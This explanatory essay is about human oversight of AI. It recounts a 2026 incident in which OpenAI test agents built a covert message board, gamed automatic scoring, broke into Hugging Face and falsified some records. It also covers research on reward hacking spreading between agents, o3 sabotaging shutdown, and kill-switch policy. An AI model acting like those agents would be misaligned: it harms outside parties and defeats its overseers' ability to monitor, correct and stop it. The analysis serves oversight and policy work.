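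An overseer can also introduce errors by overriding good decisions. Suppose a hiring program gets 10 of 100 applications wrong. A recruiter who reviews its decisions corrects half of those errors, but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 90 correct decisions. That removes 5 errors and adds 4.5, so the employer is paying for a review that only reduces the total from 10 to 9.5.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He thinks these policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable because a human is "in the loop", and by shifting blame from the officials who bought the system to the clerk who failed to overrule it. Green would have a public agency show evidence that both the system and the planned oversight work before using either,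 and then let the public review the decision.

Defenders of oversight reply that people do better with time, information and the authority to refuse. The best evidence for this may be a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a while a glitch made some of the scores wrong. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family to judge the score against.

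The design of the software matters too. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making users think before they accepted the AI's answer, for instance by deciding for themselves first, reduced overreliance more than explanations from the AI did. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped the most, so an employer who chooses software by how much staff like it would probably choose badly.

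This reply is convincing for a hotline worker with one call and a file on the family, but much weaker for a recruiter with hundreds of applications to clear by five o'clock. In IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, says that "oversight becomes symbolic" if humans are overloaded or lack the right information. A legislator who accepts the evidence from both Green and the defenders could require companies to run trials with planted errors and publish how many their overseers catch.

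### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hotline staff at least knew that a machine was advising them and what it had advised, but in July 2026 OpenAI's staff didn't know what their agents were doing.

To test how well several models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in attacking sample software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Some exercises had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could leave each other messages.

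METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. The attack was unnecessary, because many already had the answers they needed and were wrong to believe that OpenAI would also check how they had got them.

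The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and some tried to stop the theft of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

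The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* adds the detail about the two companies' contact on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents caused, and its repairs happen to wipe the board |
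| 8 July | Agents rebuild the board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI contacts it to ask whether it was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks from the first warning sign to understand what was happening, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. The people who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company noticed the attack with help from AI that sorts security alerts.

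The investigation also shows how hard it is for people to check this many agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, most of them extremely long. They couldn't read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents had lied but couldn't rule it out. In roughly 7% of the records, the original agents had falsified some entries, apparently only as small tests.

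METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. OpenAI set the date range and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming, but another company might not be.

### Would faster rules have helped?

OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to any American state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape control. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions.

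METR's later findings make the deception condition a little easier to meet, since some agents falsified their records. But in the cases METR saw, the agents did this to fool an automatic scorer, not a person, so lawyers could still argue for months about whether the condition was met.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty starts when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. (About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the European Commission might have had an argument.)

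Shorter deadlines would have changed very little, because a reporting deadline doesn't start until the company knows there is something to report. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, and the experts advising Governor Newsom want to cut this to 48 hours. OpenAI would have met even the shorter deadline, since it made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, but it had taken eight weeks to find out. Similarly, OpenAI's agents used the dormant wiki in The Next Web's headline to pass messages for two months, writing about 18,000 posts before outside researchers noticed.

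A rule requiring companies to monitor internal tests at least as carefully as their products might have worked. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, the rule wouldn't have needed monthly revision. A legislature could have passed it in 2024, and it would still have been suitable in July 2026.

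Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That doesn't mean the bill would have prevented it, but it would have required developers to have the ability to shut down a model before they started training it. OpenAI opposed the bill, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants the weaker law that replaced it to be stricter.

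So the main fault in the existing rules was their scope, though slow lawmaking explains why nobody had fixed this by July. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to adjust what companies must report as new kinds of incident appear.

### Cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid, suggests that the social part of the break-in was not a freak event, although the rest may have been, caused by impossible exercises and one unusually persistent model. Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the plan for each was recorded before the data came in.

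Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is a problem for rules that only require testing agents one at a time. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of tests when it works alone, and a regulator approves it. A company then runs 50 copies as a team. If the copies behave independently at first, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the others see that it got away with cheating, most of them may copy it, so the 1% rate, though accurate for a single agent, would be a poor guide to how the team behaves.

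Vaid's results also suggest that a human overseer who catches one agent cheating may have to stop the other agents as well, rather than just reject the cheater's work and carry on. These were experiments, not companies' actual operations, so the percentages could be quite different in practice, but the agents at OpenAI behaved in much the same way in July.

### What would an off switch have to prove?

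Several proposals would require control directly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make the largest AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. Every year, the homeland security secretary would update the definitions of who and what the bill covers, which gives it a way to keep pace with the technology. After a serious incident, the secretary could order a shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

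Lieu argues that the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June supports the bill, because the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down worldwide. The bill asks the secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version. That's an improvement, especially for a hospital that depends on the model.

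However, the bill might not have applied in July, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test no longer qualifies once the agents are inside another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion when a model gets out of the test environment.

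The bill also doesn't make companies prove in advance that the switch works. The government would check only after it had ordered a shutdown and the company had confirmed that the shutdown was done. The report Newsom commissioned is better on this point. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut models down in an emergency.

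California could also act earlier than the federal government could under Lieu's bill, which applies only after an incident has occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control, would be enough. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. Under the report's proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI to build better AI, according to Random Lengths News. Neither plan is law yet, and neither could switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

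A convincing shutdown test should happen without warning, at a moment the inspector chooses, while thousands of agents are busy. The inspector should check that every copy of the model stops within a set time, including copies in internal tests. Someone should also check that any programs the agents left on outside computers have stopped, and that customers can manage without the model.

The agents in a shutdown drill should also be in the middle of a task, because idle agents would have less reason to resist. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a set of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down before it finished. It sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

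Even a perfect switch wouldn't have been enough in July, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it until the alert. OpenAI could stop its tests, and began to do so that day. A drill should therefore also include a secret, harmless misbehaviour and measure how long staff take to notice it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who get a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, or about 180 every half hour if they were spread evenly over two days. Allowing that many would still do a lot of damage, but far less than the agents did in July.

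Microsoft is trying to build control into the model's behaviour instead. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the July problem quite directly, because an agent that accepted failure would have had no reason to attack anyone. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

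But Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. To show that the code works, Microsoft would have to give agents, alone and in teams, impossible tasks with a tempting forbidden shortcut and count how many give up honestly. It would need many trials, because even if 10,000 produced no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). That would mean about nine violations among 30,000 agents, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. This estimate also holds only if the agents can't tell a trial from real work.

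### How likely is loss of control?

Experts disagree widely about this. Yampolskiy has put the chance that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity above 99%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, estimated in 2023 that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

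The last large survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, found more moderate views. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, or 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI. These answers are three years old, and they also depend partly on the wording, since the second question describes a narrower event that shouldn't be more likely.

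Others think the risk is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. They think people will keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. They argue that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable with less important ones. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure how far automated AI research will speed up progress or create severe risks, and whether slowing it down would be worth the downsides, but they want governments to prepare.

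The July break-in fits parts of each view. It resembled what Christiano describes, since agents attacked a company to learn about their grading. But they showed no sign of trying to take over anything larger, the damage was limited, and Hugging Face stopped them with the kind of ordinary defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A sceptic could reasonably call it a security failure at a company that had left its monitoring off.

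That reading is less comforting than it sounds, because the sceptics' optimism depends on companies using ordinary controls. OpenAI had more money and expertise for this than almost anyone, and it still didn't notice for weeks. Even someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could want an inspector to check that the monitoring is on.
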